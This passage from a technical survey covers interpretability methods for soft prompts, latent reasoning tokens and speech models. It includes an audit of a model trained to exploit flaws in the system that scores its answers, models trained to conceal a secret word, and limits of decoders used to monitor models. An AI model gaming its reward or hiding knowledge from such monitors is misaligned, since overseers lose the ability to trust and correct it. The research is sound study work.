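| Learned words | The word must be trained inside a sentence | Synonyms, or a paragraph written by a second model | Plug-in evaluation |
| Soft2Hard | None beyond the soft prompt, but the recipe needs the training images | Detection instruction | Detection score, compared with the same recipe without the soft prompt |

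The tests in the last column catch different errors. Measuring overlap with the true description catches fluent text about the wrong task, but a lucky guess passes, and the test misses any shortcut that the official description leaves out. Using the text as a prompt catches descriptions that have no effect, but "lack" passes, and a correct description can fail if no written instruction has the same effect as the vectors. Repeating the procedure without the soft prompt, or with an untrained one, measures how much of the result comes from guessing. InSPEcT's copies from early in training are close to such a control, and Soft2Hard has a full one.

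The methods also differ in who can use them. A customer who buys a soft prompt usually has the vectors and the base model but not the training data, so they cannot use SALVE's search or the Soft2Hard recipe. The seller decides whether to train the prompt inside phrases. The customer can still use InSPEcT or a ready-made translator, or ask the model directly. Asking about the Gemma prompt that was placed before the user's message produced answers like "Rewrite." Of these three methods, only InSPEcT has detected an unintended rule that a prompt had learned. It did so by comparing word counts over ten prompts and many stages of training, which a customer with one prompt cannot do.

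## Can a model be trained to translate hidden states into sentences?

InSPEcT describes a soft prompt using a model that was not trained for the task, while the translator of Kongsomjit and colleagues needed thousands of soft prompts with known labels. Nobody has such labels for latent reasoning tokens. Some researchers have instead tried training a decoder, a language model that turns hidden states into text, on hidden states from ordinary writing, where a correct description is available. Others have tried training the latent reasoning model itself so that its vectors can be decoded.

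### Decoders trained on ordinary text

Pan and colleagues introduced **LatentQA** in 2024. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), each training example combines hidden states, a question and an answer. A commercial language model writes an instruction, for example to talk like a pirate, and a question and answer about it. The target model then processes a conversation under that instruction, and the researchers store its hidden states. A copy of the target model, called the decoder, receives these hidden states with the question and learns to write the answer. In some examples, the stored hidden states come only from the conversation after the instruction, so the decoder must detect the instruction's effect on later words.

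**Activation oracles.** LatentQA decoders had been trained and tested on narrow tasks. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used more varied training data to get a decoder that answers any question about a hidden state. The input gives the layer number, one placeholder for each vector, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the decoder's second layer, each vector $v_i$ is added to the hidden state $h_i$ of its placeholder:

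$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \cdot \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The scaling gives every added vector the same length as the hidden state it joins, wherever it came from.

The training data contain the LatentQA conversations, seven classification tasks rephrased as yes/no questions, and a task that needs no labels. In the last task, the decoder receives hidden states from up to 20 neighbouring tokens and has to write the tokens that came before or after them. The full set has about a million examples, and training on it took ten GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

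In one test, 20 models had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method based on hidden states. Karvonen and colleagues also report that the oracle is often wrong, and that it answers even when its confidence is low because it was not trained to express uncertainty.

**Natural language autoencoders.** These need no questions or answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the target model together. The verbaliser V receives one hidden state h in place of a word's embedding and writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor R receives only the explanation and has to reproduce the hidden state. Training minimises the average squared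 error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h} \, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)} \lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2$$

The researchers compare this with the error from always guessing the average hidden state. A score of 0 means no improvement on that guess, and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

This loss does not require the explanation to be readable. Without preparation, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never received a mid-layer hidden state as an input embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked what a model reading the text must be "thinking about". This brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8. The explanations kept the style of the summaries, and the researchers acknowledge that training on the summaries introduces unknown biases. Paraphrasing the explanations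 or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relies on their meaning rather than a hidden code.

In one example, the explanation of Claude Opus 4.6's hidden state at the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line of the couplet. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's hidden state. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. The explanation therefore had some connection to what the model was going to write, although putting "mouse" into the explanation may simply have made that word more likely.

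### Where does the content come from?

A decoder can answer correctly without getting much information from the hidden state. For example, a decoder given hidden states for the words "United States" and asked about the country's currency may recognise the country and supply "dollar" from its own training. Its correct answer wouldn't show that the target model's hidden states encoded the currency.

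Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on six sets of such questions, which earlier studies had used to evaluate decoders. They gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question, but not the hidden states. The Llama 3.1 8B copy answered 64 per cent correctly on average, the same as a LatentQA decoder. The Ministral 8B copy answered 68 per cent correctly, compared with 61 per cent for the decoder.

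They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's hidden states, then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama. This method again averaged about 64 per cent. The hidden states evidently contain enough of the input for a decoder to recover it and answer questions from it. A Ministral decoder reading Llama's hidden states scored 20 per cent or less on every set, so decoders don't transfer easily between model families.

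These results show that the benchmarks can't distinguish reading from guessing, which leaves open whether the decoders also read something more. A better test would use facts that the target model has learned and the decoder hasn't. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues created such a test, PersonaQA, in which a model learns invented biographies and then receives only a person's name. LatentQA decoders did not beat chance by a statistically significant margin. When the decoder had learned something the target model had not, it tended to answer from what it had learned.

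There is some doubt about how well LatentQA can be reproduced. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to get it to work from the released code and trained model, but Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained working decoders on the same data.

Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of PersonaQA with 100 invented people and six facts about each, such as a favourite food. The oracle had never seen the biographies, and the input was only "My name is" followed by the name. On open models, the oracle was about 14 per cent accurate, compared with about 5 per cent for an untrained decoder. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35 per cent. The models fine-tuned on the biographies answered over 80 per cent of open questions when asked directly. The oracle therefore recovers some knowledge that is absent from both the input text and its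 own training, but misses most of it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an autoencoder has an advantage because it isn't given a question that could suggest an answer. On a test item about bypassing electronic locks, one of their own question-answering decoders invented an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. Rewording a question could also raise or lower such decoders' scores by 10 points.

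Their strongest demonstration only partly answers the objection. They audited a model trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers. Its training documents included a fictional Oxford study of these flaws. The autoencoder's explanations sometimes mentioned the study, although the autoencoder was not trained on those documents. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained that knowledge. The demonstration shows that the method can bring the knowledge out, which is useful in an audit, but it doesn't show that the hidden state contained it.

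Autoencoder explanations also contain false claims about the text. For a passage on Korean history, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. General themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

False details survive partly because the training loss rewards an explanation for distinguishing one hidden state from others, which a false but related detail can do. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment on 40 conversations, in which a model used the explanation to pick the true account of a hidden state over a rival account. The model picked the true account in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other hidden states. When the rival was a fluent version of the true account with one, two or four claims falsified, it picked correctly only 56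 to 64 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar criticism.

More training may not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training on Claude models, while *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased even as the explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen proposes changing the squared-error reward, which depends only on the average of the hidden states that fit an explanation. Two explanations with the same average earn the same reward even if they fit different ranges of hidden states. Chen's method, Flow-NLA, models the whole range, and it slowed the growth of unsupported details in three model families without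 making the explanations less useful. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports fewer false claims with extensions that include reading several layers and positions together. In its tests, every score improved early in training, but some auditing scores fell as training continued.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems in the oracles' training too, both in the LatentQA conversations and in the task of predicting surrounding text. It proposes better conversations and input from several layers, but says larger gains would probably come from a better label-free task, which nobody has found yet.

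### Moving from text to non-text tokens

The main studies of all three methods use hidden states from written text. No one appears to have published work applying the methods to latent reasoning tokens. For soft prompts, the most similar method is Kongsomjit and colleagues' translator, which was trained directly on soft prompts.

Activation oracles tolerate some changes of input. They work on fine-tuned copies of the target model, and on the difference between two models' hidden states, although their training included neither. This is encouraging for Coconut and CODI, which are also fine-tuned versions of ordinary models. But latent reasoning changes the model's input as well as its weights, since the model processes vectors that no text would have produced. Such a change can be large. The hidden states of the Gemma soft prompt for conciseness, for example, lay far from those of ordinary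 text. Scaling a vector to the usual length would leave its direction unfamiliar, and a decoder would still write fluent sentences about it, whether or not they were accurate.

The objection about invented content is also harder to rule out for latent reasoning. In the puzzle about Carmen's crosswords and sudokus, every latent token can draw on the question through attention. A decoder might recover the question from the hidden state, do the arithmetic itself and report "8 sudokus take 40 minutes", whether or not the token contains 40. As a control, researchers could give the decoder a hidden state from the end of the question, before any latent step. If it reported 40 just as often, its report on the latent token would be weak evidence that the token contains 40.

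### Training the reasoning model to be readable

**SentenceLens.** Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*, built a model in which each latent token stands for a whole sentence. They first trained GPT-2 as an encoder and decoder. The encoder processes the question and the steps so far, and passes only its last hidden state to the decoder, which has to write the next step. They then froze the decoder and trained a reasoning model to produce these vectors itself:

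$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n-1} \log p_{\text{dec}}\big(s_{t+1} \mid \hat{h}_{t+1}\big)$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the next written step and $\hat{h}_{t+1}$ is the reasoning model's predicted vector for it. The loss is low when the vector makes the frozen decoder write the correct step. A second term pulls the vector towards the encoder's vector for that step and away from those for other steps. After training, the model can use each predicted vector directly as its next input, as in Coconut, and decoding is optional.

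In one variant, the encoder's vectors also had to resemble vectors that record the wording of the step. The table below shows GPT-2's accuracy in per cent. In every column except the first, the model reasons entirely in vectors.

| Task | Explicit chain of thought | Coconut | Sentence model | Sentence model tied to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA (logic) | 77.5 | 97.0 | 92.6 | 81.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 35.7 | 34.0 | 37.0 | 35.5 |
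| GSM8K (mathematics) | 43.4 | 34.1 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Blocksworld (planning) | 84.3 | 37.9 | 70.5 | 80.8 |

Whether tying latent tokens to wording hurts performance depends on the task. On ProsQA, Coconut, which sets no target for its latent tokens, did best, and the variant tied to wording scored 11 points lower than the plain sentence model. Hwang and colleagues suggest that keeping several possibilities open helps with these puzzles, and that this is difficult when each vector has to match one sentence. On Blocksworld, tying the tokens to wording helped, and both sentence models did far better than Coconut.

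SentenceLens applies the trained decoder to the latent tokens and to hidden states from earlier layers. In one example, the question was why a hungry person would go fishing. The decoder turned the final latent tokens into sentences such as "Fishing is a recreational activity that people engage in for fun." The model chose "catching fish", even though "have fun" was also an option. The decoded sentences are readable but would make a poor argument for that answer. GPT-4o mostly rated chains of decoded sentences above 3 out of 5 but below written reasoning, and they scored lowest on soundness.

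This decoder receives only the vector, so it can't copy from the question. But it has learned what reasoning steps look like and will write one for almost any vector. Readings from earlier layers need more caution because the loss applies only to the final vector.

*SIM-CoT* (Wei et al., 2025) adds a decoder during training, with the same design as the reasoning model, and trains each latent token so that the decoder can produce one particular step of the written solution from it. Users can remove the decoder after training or keep it to read the tokens. *LatentRAG* (2026) uses a similar loss in a search system, where the language model has to reconstruct written thoughts and search queries from latent tokens.

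Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the decoder roughly doubles the number of parameters to train, and that the one-to-one assignment leaves some tokens without a target. In their data, 99 per cent of the solutions have fewer than six steps, so the last of six latent tokens usually has nothing to encode. The last three tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with one another, compared with 0.59 for the first three.

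**PMPS.** The same team's own method compares latent tokens with the hidden states of written reasoning through a set of learned categories, 24 of them for GPT-2. The model writes out the solution as well as solving the problem with latent tokens, and a small network sorts both kinds of hidden state into the categories. One half of the new loss is

$$\bar{\phi}_j(k) = \sum_i A_{ji} \, \phi_i(k), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{half}} = -\operatorname{mean}_j \sum_k Q_{jk} \log \bar{\phi}_j(k)$$

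$Q_{jk}$ is the degree to which written token j belongs to category k, $\phi_i(k)$ is the probability of that category for latent token i, and $A_{ji}$ is how strongly the method matches written token j to latent token i. The first formula blends the latent tokens' predictions for written token j, and the second averages the prediction error over all written tokens. The loss is low when the latent tokens matched to a written token predict its category. The other half works in the opposite direction. The method restricts the model less than SIM-CoT does because a latent token can cover parts of several steps. However, it provides no decoder and doesn't ensure that a latent token can be put into words.

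The team trained all the methods below on the same mathematics problems. The figures are accuracies in per cent on GSM8k.

| Model | Explicit chain of thought | Coconut | CODI | SIM-CoT | PMPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.5 | 36.5 | 40.9 | 42.1 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 59.8 | 15.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 46.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63.0 | 40.0 | 53.9 | 56.0 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 71.3 | 12.0 | 54.3 | 61.4 | 63.5 |

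On these problems, supervising the steps gave higher accuracy than CODI, another latent reasoning method, in every model. On GPT-2, PMPS also beat written reasoning, but by only about 24 of 1,319 problems. On the larger models, written reasoning was 6 to 13 points more accurate. On the harder MATH benchmark, PMPS was only about half as accurate as written reasoning.

Li, Chen and colleagues used the logit lens to read the PMPS tokens. In one problem, Janet pays $500 for material and $800 for a jeweller, then 10 per cent of the total for insurance. The second latent token decoded to 1300 and the fourth to 130, both correct intermediate results, and the model correctly answered 1430. The last three SIM-CoT tokens all decoded to the same list, with 1300 first, and that model wrongly answered 1330. The team show only a few such examples and no overall score. They write that the readings don't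 establish a one-to-one match with written steps or a causal explanation of the answer.

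## What do the hidden states at speech positions contain?

Researchers can check a reading of a speech position against the recording's transcript, which gives the correct word for each moment. Sternberg and colleagues did this for models trained on interleaved speech and text. They found that the written form of a spoken word often appears in the middle layers, although the models never learned to transcribe. They call this *implicit latent transcription*.

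Their main model is a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 that also processes 500 speech units. A third of its training tokens came from interleaved sequences. For the main test, the researchers wrote 282 short prompts, such as "The capital of France is", that each have one correct completion, and had a synthetic voice read them.

### Speech, then text, then speech

The vocabulary of such a model contains both word pieces and speech units, so the logit lens assigns probabilities to both. Sternberg and colleagues added up the probabilities for each type at every layer. When the input was speech, speech units had the larger total in layers 0 to 2, word pieces in layers 2 to 25, and speech units again in layers 26 to 28. When the input was text, word pieces had the larger total throughout.

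There are far more text items than speech units, so text could get a higher count for that reason alone. The researchers therefore repeated the count using only the 200 most probable items at each point, and the pattern stayed the same.

The return to speech at the end is easy to explain, because the model usually has to predict another speech unit there. The long middle stage is more surprising, but a high probability for text in general doesn't mean that the text matches what the speaker said. Checking that requires a separate test.

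### Finding a word that spans several positions

Half the spoken words in the prompts cover six positions or more. The first of these may carry only the opening sound, and the best position to read varies from word to word. Sternberg and colleagues count a word as recovered if its written form is among the ten highest-ranked candidates at *any* of its positions, in *any*, layer up to layer L:

$$\text{Recall@10}(L) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{w \in D} \mathbf{1}\Big[\exists\, \ell \le L,\; i \in S(w) : \; y_w \in \text{Top10}\big(p_i^{(\ell)}\big)\Big]$$

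D is the set of spoken words, S(w) is the set of positions of word w, $y_w$ is its written form, and $p_i^{(\ell)}$ gives the candidates' scores at position i and layer ℓ. If the tokeniser splits a word, only the first piece has to match.

This measure is generous because a word has about 170 chances to appear (six positions times 28 layers), each with ten candidates, so a common word could easily turn up by luck. As a control, the researchers took 20 other words of similar frequency for each spoken word and scored them the same way. If a method merely favoured common words, the control words would score just as high.

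In the main model, all three methods recovered far more of the spoken words than of the control words. LatentLens recovered 68.1 per cent of the spoken words and 14.8 per cent of the control words, while a linear probe recovered 87.7 per cent and 9.3 per cent. The logit lens recovered 61.9 per cent of the spoken words. The methods choose from different lists, so the differences between their scores mean less than the gap between each method's score and its control. The logit lens ranks the model's whole vocabulary, the probe ranks the 10,000 most frequent text tokens plus the test words, and LatentLens ranks the test words and a set of random distractors.

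Stricter versions of the measure give lower figures for the logit lens. The correct word ranked first in 37.2 per cent of cases. It was among the top ten at the word's last position in 33.9 per cent of cases, and at its first position in only 9.2 per cent. In layers where the word appeared, it was usually at only one or two positions. Of the recovered words, 38 per cent remained readable for at least five layers in a row. Checking one position in one layer at random will therefore usually find nothing, even when the word is readable elsewhere in the model.

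### Why the two lenses swap places on natural speech

Sternberg and colleagues repeated the test on 2,100 recordings of real speakers, 300 from each of seven collections. The table shows the percentage of spoken words recovered.

| Model | Speech | Logit lens | LatentLens | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, one third interleaved | Prompts | 61.9 | 68.1 | 87.7 |
| | Natural | 71.7 | 40.3 | 89.4 |
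| Llama, two thirds interleaved | Prompts | 49.1 | 71.9 | 81.7 |
| | Natural | 57.7 | 51.7 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5, one third interleaved | Prompts | 32.9 | 58.7 | 87.1 |
| | Natural | 40.8 | 43.6 | 88.0 |

With natural speech, the logit lens improved in all three models and LatentLens got worse, which reversed their ranking in both Llama models. Probes could still recover the words, so LatentLens's drop probably comes from its method of finding them.

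One likely cause is that Sternberg and colleagues used one averaged text vector per word, instead of vectors from individual sentences as in the original LatentLens. Averaging mixes a word's different meanings and contexts, and natural speech has more varied contexts than prompts built from a few sentence patterns. Running the original LatentLens on the same recordings would test this.

The share of words recovered also depends on the recordings. In the main model, LatentLens recovered 76.3 per cent of the words in VCTK, a collection of sentences read aloud, and 68.3 per cent in spoken descriptions of photographs. It recovered only 26.3 per cent in VoxPopuli, which contains speeches from the European Parliament, and 24.5 per cent in spoken Wikipedia articles. Natural speech evidently doesn't prevent recovery when the sentences are simple. The average score across the seven collections is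 52 per cent, well above the overall figure of 40.3 per cent, presumably because the collections with low scores have longer recordings and so contribute more words.

The number of candidates may also differ between the prompts and natural speech. The control for LatentLens scored 14.8 per cent on the prompts but 6.3 per cent on natural speech, as would happen if each word had more competitors there. Relative to its control, LatentLens did slightly better on natural speech (6.4 times the control's score) than on the prompts (4.6 times).

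Five of the seven collections also supplied training data for the models, so familiarity with the material could explain why the logit lens improved. It can't explain why LatentLens's scores dropped, because they were highest on the two collections that weren't used in training.

### Half-heard words and words not yet spoken

Some logit lens readings change as more of a word is heard. The recording of "white" first gave "why", "kingdom" first gave "king", and "teacher" gave "tea", then "teach", then the full word. Other readings end up wrong. The recording of "lime" gave "lie" and then "line", a mistake a person could also make. Sternberg and colleagues present these as individual examples and didn't count how often each kind occurs.

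The hidden states also contain words that the speaker hasn't said. In the main model, the logit lens recovered the next word of the prompt in 23.9 per cent of cases. The next word is harder to recover because "United", for example, can be followed by "Kingdom" or "States". The missing answer at the end of a prompt is less ambiguous, and the lens recovered it in 41.6 per cent of cases. These readings can't be transcriptions, since the answer was never in the recording. For "The capital of the United Kingdom is", one reading was "London".

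Training on interleaved sequences encourages the model to prepare the next word as text. Speech can switch to text between any two words, and a model predicts the next word better if it already has the written form ready. The researchers did not find that models consistently transcribed a word before predicting the next, so the two steps may overlap.

A similar effect appears in a model that can listen and speak at the same time. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) reports logit-lens readings taken from the middle layers as a user asked about "their pros and cons". At "their" the readings included "pro", at "pros" they included "and", and at "and" they included "cons".

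### What kind of training produces the text?

To find the source of the effect, Sternberg and colleagues trained versions of the same 3-billion-parameter Llama on different data mixtures. Some started from the finished text model and others from random weights. The figures are Recall@10 percentages with the logit lens.

| Starting weights | Training data | Current word | Next word | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
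| Text model | One third interleaved (released model) | 61.9 | 23.9 | 41.6 |
| Text model | One third interleaved (retrained) | 48.8 | 15.3 | 26.4 |
| Text model | Two thirds interleaved | 49.1 | 15.8 | 24.0 |
| Text model | Five sixths interleaved | 2.7 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Text model | Speech and text, not interleaved | 3.8 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Text model | Speech only | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random | Speech and text, not interleaved | 5.8 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
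| Random | One third interleaved | 2.2 | 5.8 | 7.2 |

By this measure, both starting from a text model and interleaving speech with text are necessary. A text model trained on speech and text without interleaving recovered 3.75 per cent of the spoken words, and interleaving without starting from a text model did no better. Too much interleaving also removes the effect. Recall dropped to 2.66 per cent when interleaved data made up five sixths of the mixture. The researchers suggest that the model then gets too little pure speech and pure text, but they didn't test this.

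The released and retrained models differ by 13 points although they follow the same recipe, so small differences in the table mean little. A drop from 49 to 3 is too large to dismiss. However, this comparison used only the logit lens, which can miss words that a probe would find.

Sternberg and colleagues also compared transcription with factual knowledge across their models. A model passed a knowledge item if it gave a spoken true statement ("The color of a banana is yellow") a higher probability than a false one ("The color of a banana is red"). Models that recovered more spoken words tended to know more facts, with a rank correlation of 0.70 (the reported p-value of 0.005 corresponds to about 14 models). The two abilities could be correlated without being directly linked, because starting from a text model would probably improve both. They treat the result only as an association.

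### Models that receive continuous audio features

In models that receive continuous vectors, an adapter has already fitted the audio to the language model's input. Ògúnrèmí and colleagues, in *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, applied embedding lookup to the adapter's output, before the language model had processed it. They studied SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal on 1,000 recordings in each of twelve languages. They subtracted the average embedding from every vector before comparing directions, and then put each spoken word through four checks in turn:

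1. If one of the nearest vocabulary items is the spoken word itself, it counts as transcription.
2. If one is the word's translation, it counts as translation.
3. If one has a sufficiently similar meaning, it counts as a semantic match.
4. If the nearest items, read in order, contain more than half of the word's sounds, it counts as transliteration.

At most about half the words passed any check, depending on the model and language. This is still much better than embedding lookup has done on soft prompts. For the French "il est mort à Osaka mardi" (he died in Osaka on Tuesday), the lookup returned "died" for "mort", a translation, and "Sunday" for "mardi", a word only related in meaning.

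Most of the nearest items were English regardless of the language spoken, including over 90 per cent in SALMONN and Phi-4-Multimodal. In SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, they were often English translations or related words, even for languages that SALMONN was never trained on. In Phi-4-Multimodal, they were mostly English word pieces that sound like the original, such as "mixtures", "aris" and "ari" for the French "mari" (husband).

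Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suggest that the encoder explains the difference. SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio use encoders from Whisper, which learned both to transcribe speech and to translate it into English. The encoder in Phi-4-Multimodal learned only to transcribe. This explanation is plausible, but the three models also differ in their adapters, language models and training data. The transliteration check is lenient, because a short word can pass if two or three sounds happen to match.

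The words that failed every check may still have been present in the vectors. A linear probe on the adapter's output identified 69.7 per cent of words in Qwen2-Audio, 38.8 per cent in SALMONN and 32.3 per cent in Phi-4-Multimodal. In the two Whisper-based models, the probe was more accurate on the encoder's output than on the adapter's. The adapter lost some detail about individual words, but it brought sentences with similar meanings closer together in all three models.

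### Are speech models transcription pipelines in disguise?

If speech turns into text inside the model, the model might behave like the older systems that transcribe first and pass the transcript to a language model. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, turns this idea into a testable prediction. Let A be the audio, T its transcript and Y the correct answer to a task. The extra information in the audio is

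$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$$

where I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. For identifying the topic of a news story, ΔI should be close to zero. For detecting sarcasm, it should be larger. The hypothesis is that when ΔI is near zero, a speech model gives the same answers as a pipeline built on the same language model, including the same mistakes.

Both systems must use the same language model, since otherwise they could disagree just because one reasons better. Billa therefore paired Whisper with the language model inside each speech model, for example Llama 3.1 8B for Ultravox. He measured their agreement on individual questions with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level.

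Ultravox agreed closely with its pipeline, with a kappa of 0.93 on news topics, 0.78 on common-sense questions and 0.75 on the sentiment of film reviews. When both systems got a news topic wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96 per cent of the time. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its own pipeline, with kappas from 0.54 to 0.85.

This kind of agreement doesn't show that Ultravox produces a transcript internally. In 81 per cent of the shared errors on news topics, the transcript was correct, so the mistake came from the language model that both systems use. Ultravox could extract the same content in some other form and still make that mistake.

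**Reading the internal text.** Billa then applied the logit lens to Ultravox's audio positions. Hardly any of the top predictions in the first half of the network occurred in the transcript, but 34 per cent did at layer 31. The words are clearest at the end of the network because Ultravox answers in text, whereas in the interleaved models they fade before the output, where the model has to produce speech units. The count includes any word from the transcript, so some matches may be predictions of the next word. For Qwen2-Audio the figure peaked at 23 per cent, but it includes positions outside the audio, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

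Billa tested how useful this text is by giving it to a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B and comparing that model's answers with Ultravox's.

| Task | Kappa, Whisper pipeline and Ultravox | Kappa, Llama with lens text and Ultravox | Accuracy with lens text (%) | Ultravox accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.93 | 0.94 | 88.1 | 86.7 |
| Film reviews | 0.74 | 0.14 | 51.3 | 84.2 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.80 | 0.25 | 33.1 | 66.9 |
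| Emotion in dialogue | 0.56 | 0.15 | 22.4 | 42.1 |

A few words like "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify a news topic. On film reviews, accuracy from the recovered text was close to the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing. Ultravox itself scored 84 per cent, so it must have had information about the review that the logit lens did not recover. The lens therefore recovers only part of the speech input, and a person using it to monitor the model could miss a "not" that reverses the meaning of a sentence.

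Billa also removed text-related information from the hidden states with LEACE, a method that deletes the directions from which a linear classifier could recover a chosen property. Here the property was the first word of the recording, and LEACE deleted 159 dimensions. Accuracy fell to between 0 and 0.3 per cent on every task in both models. Deleting 159 random dimensions lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics only from 82.9 to 78.9 per cent.

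Billa concludes that the models need these text representations. The experiment shows that the deleted directions matter, but perhaps for a different reason. Film reviews have only two possible labels, so a model that understood nothing but still answered would get about half of them right. A score of 0 means the model no longer produced usable answers. The deletion also applied while the model was writing, so it may have destroyed the model's ability to write a label rather than its ability to understand speech. Applying the same deletion to written questions would help to distinguish these two explanations.

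### The gap between speech and text

Models that convert speech into something like text often answer spoken questions less accurately than written ones, though they should do about equally well on both. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same questions in both forms, using SpeechMMLU, a spoken version of a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and a spoken version of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of reasoning tasks. The gaps below are written accuracy minus spoken accuracy, in percentage points.

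| Model | Gap on SpeechMMLU | Gap on BBH | Speech–text similarity in middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.3 | 12.8 | Clear |
| MiniCPM-o | 7.0 | 7.7 | Clear |
| LLaMA-Omni | about 59 | about 12 | Broad, less specific to certain layers |
| Qwen2-Audio | 43.1 | 2.2 | Weak |

Most of Qwen2.5-Omni's gap on BBH comes from one of the four tasks, in which the model has to follow a chain of statements about who is lying. In a separate run, it answered 89.6 per cent of that task's questions correctly in writing and 52.0 per cent in speech. There was no gap on a navigation task.

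These results also limit how far the pipeline hypothesis holds. On BBH, a pipeline that transcribed the audio first scored 67.4 per cent, and the direct spoken route scored 59.9. On SpeechMMLU, the pipeline scored 11 points lower than the direct route. In both tests the correct answers depend only on the words, so the hypothesis predicts equal scores. Where the pipeline did worse, transcription errors and changes in the layout of the questions and options may be part of the reason.

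**Similar vectors, different answers.** *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) links the gap closely to how similar a model's speech and text representations are. Hsu and colleagues tested whether similarity is enough. They matched each stretch of speech to its written token and compared the two sets of hidden states with centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle HK_XH,\; HK_YH\rangle}{\lVert HK_XH\rVert \, \lVert HK_YH\rVert}, \qquad K_X = XX^\top, \quad K_Y = YY^\top$$

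X contains the speech vectors and Y the text vectors. $K_X$ holds the inner product of every pair of speech vectors, $K_Y$ does the same for text, and H subtracts the averages. CKA is high when pairs of positions with similar speech vectors also have similar text vectors. Rotating either whole set leaves CKA unchanged, so it can be high even if the speech and text vectors for "Paris" point in different directions.

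In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, similarity rose in the middle layers, which fits the text stage in the interleaved models. But the answers still diverged in later layers. At each layer, the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer minus that of its strongest competitor. On 233 BBH questions that Qwen2.5-Omni answered correctly only in text, this margin was on average 0.14 higher for text in the last six layers. On 107 questions it answered correctly only in speech, the margin was 0.23 higher for speech. The researchers chose these groups by their final answers, so a difference near the output is unsurprising. The measurement locates the divergence but doesn't explain its cause.

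Similarity doesn't reliably predict the size of the gap. Qwen2-Audio has weak similarity and a large gap on SpeechMMLU, which fits a simpler explanation, but it has the smallest gap on BBH.

The gap between speech and text may arise partly because speech takes up many more positions, with its meaning spread thinly across them. In the last layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, the final position before the answer spread its attention over 3.7 times as many tokens for speech as for text. When Hsu and colleagues artificially concentrated this attention, the model favoured one answer over the other more strongly, whether or not that answer was right. The experiment therefore doesn't show that concentrating attention would close the gap.

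Speeding up the audio by 20 per cent corrected 61 of the 178 BBH answers that had been wrong only when the question was spoken. Overall accuracy on the 1,000 questions rose by 2.2 points, or 22 answers, so the change must also have made at least 39 right answers wrong. Because each question has two possible answers, almost any disturbance would turn some wrong answers into right ones.

*Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) describes another explanation from earlier work, in which speech and text vectors point in similar directions but differ in length. Hsu and colleagues tried a rough correction for such differences, adjusting the speech vectors at the input to match the average and spread of text vectors, but accuracy on BBH fell from 62.3 to 46.8 per cent. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that errors such as reading "lime" as "line" may also contribute, but nobody has measured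 how much.

### Tone, speaker and emotion

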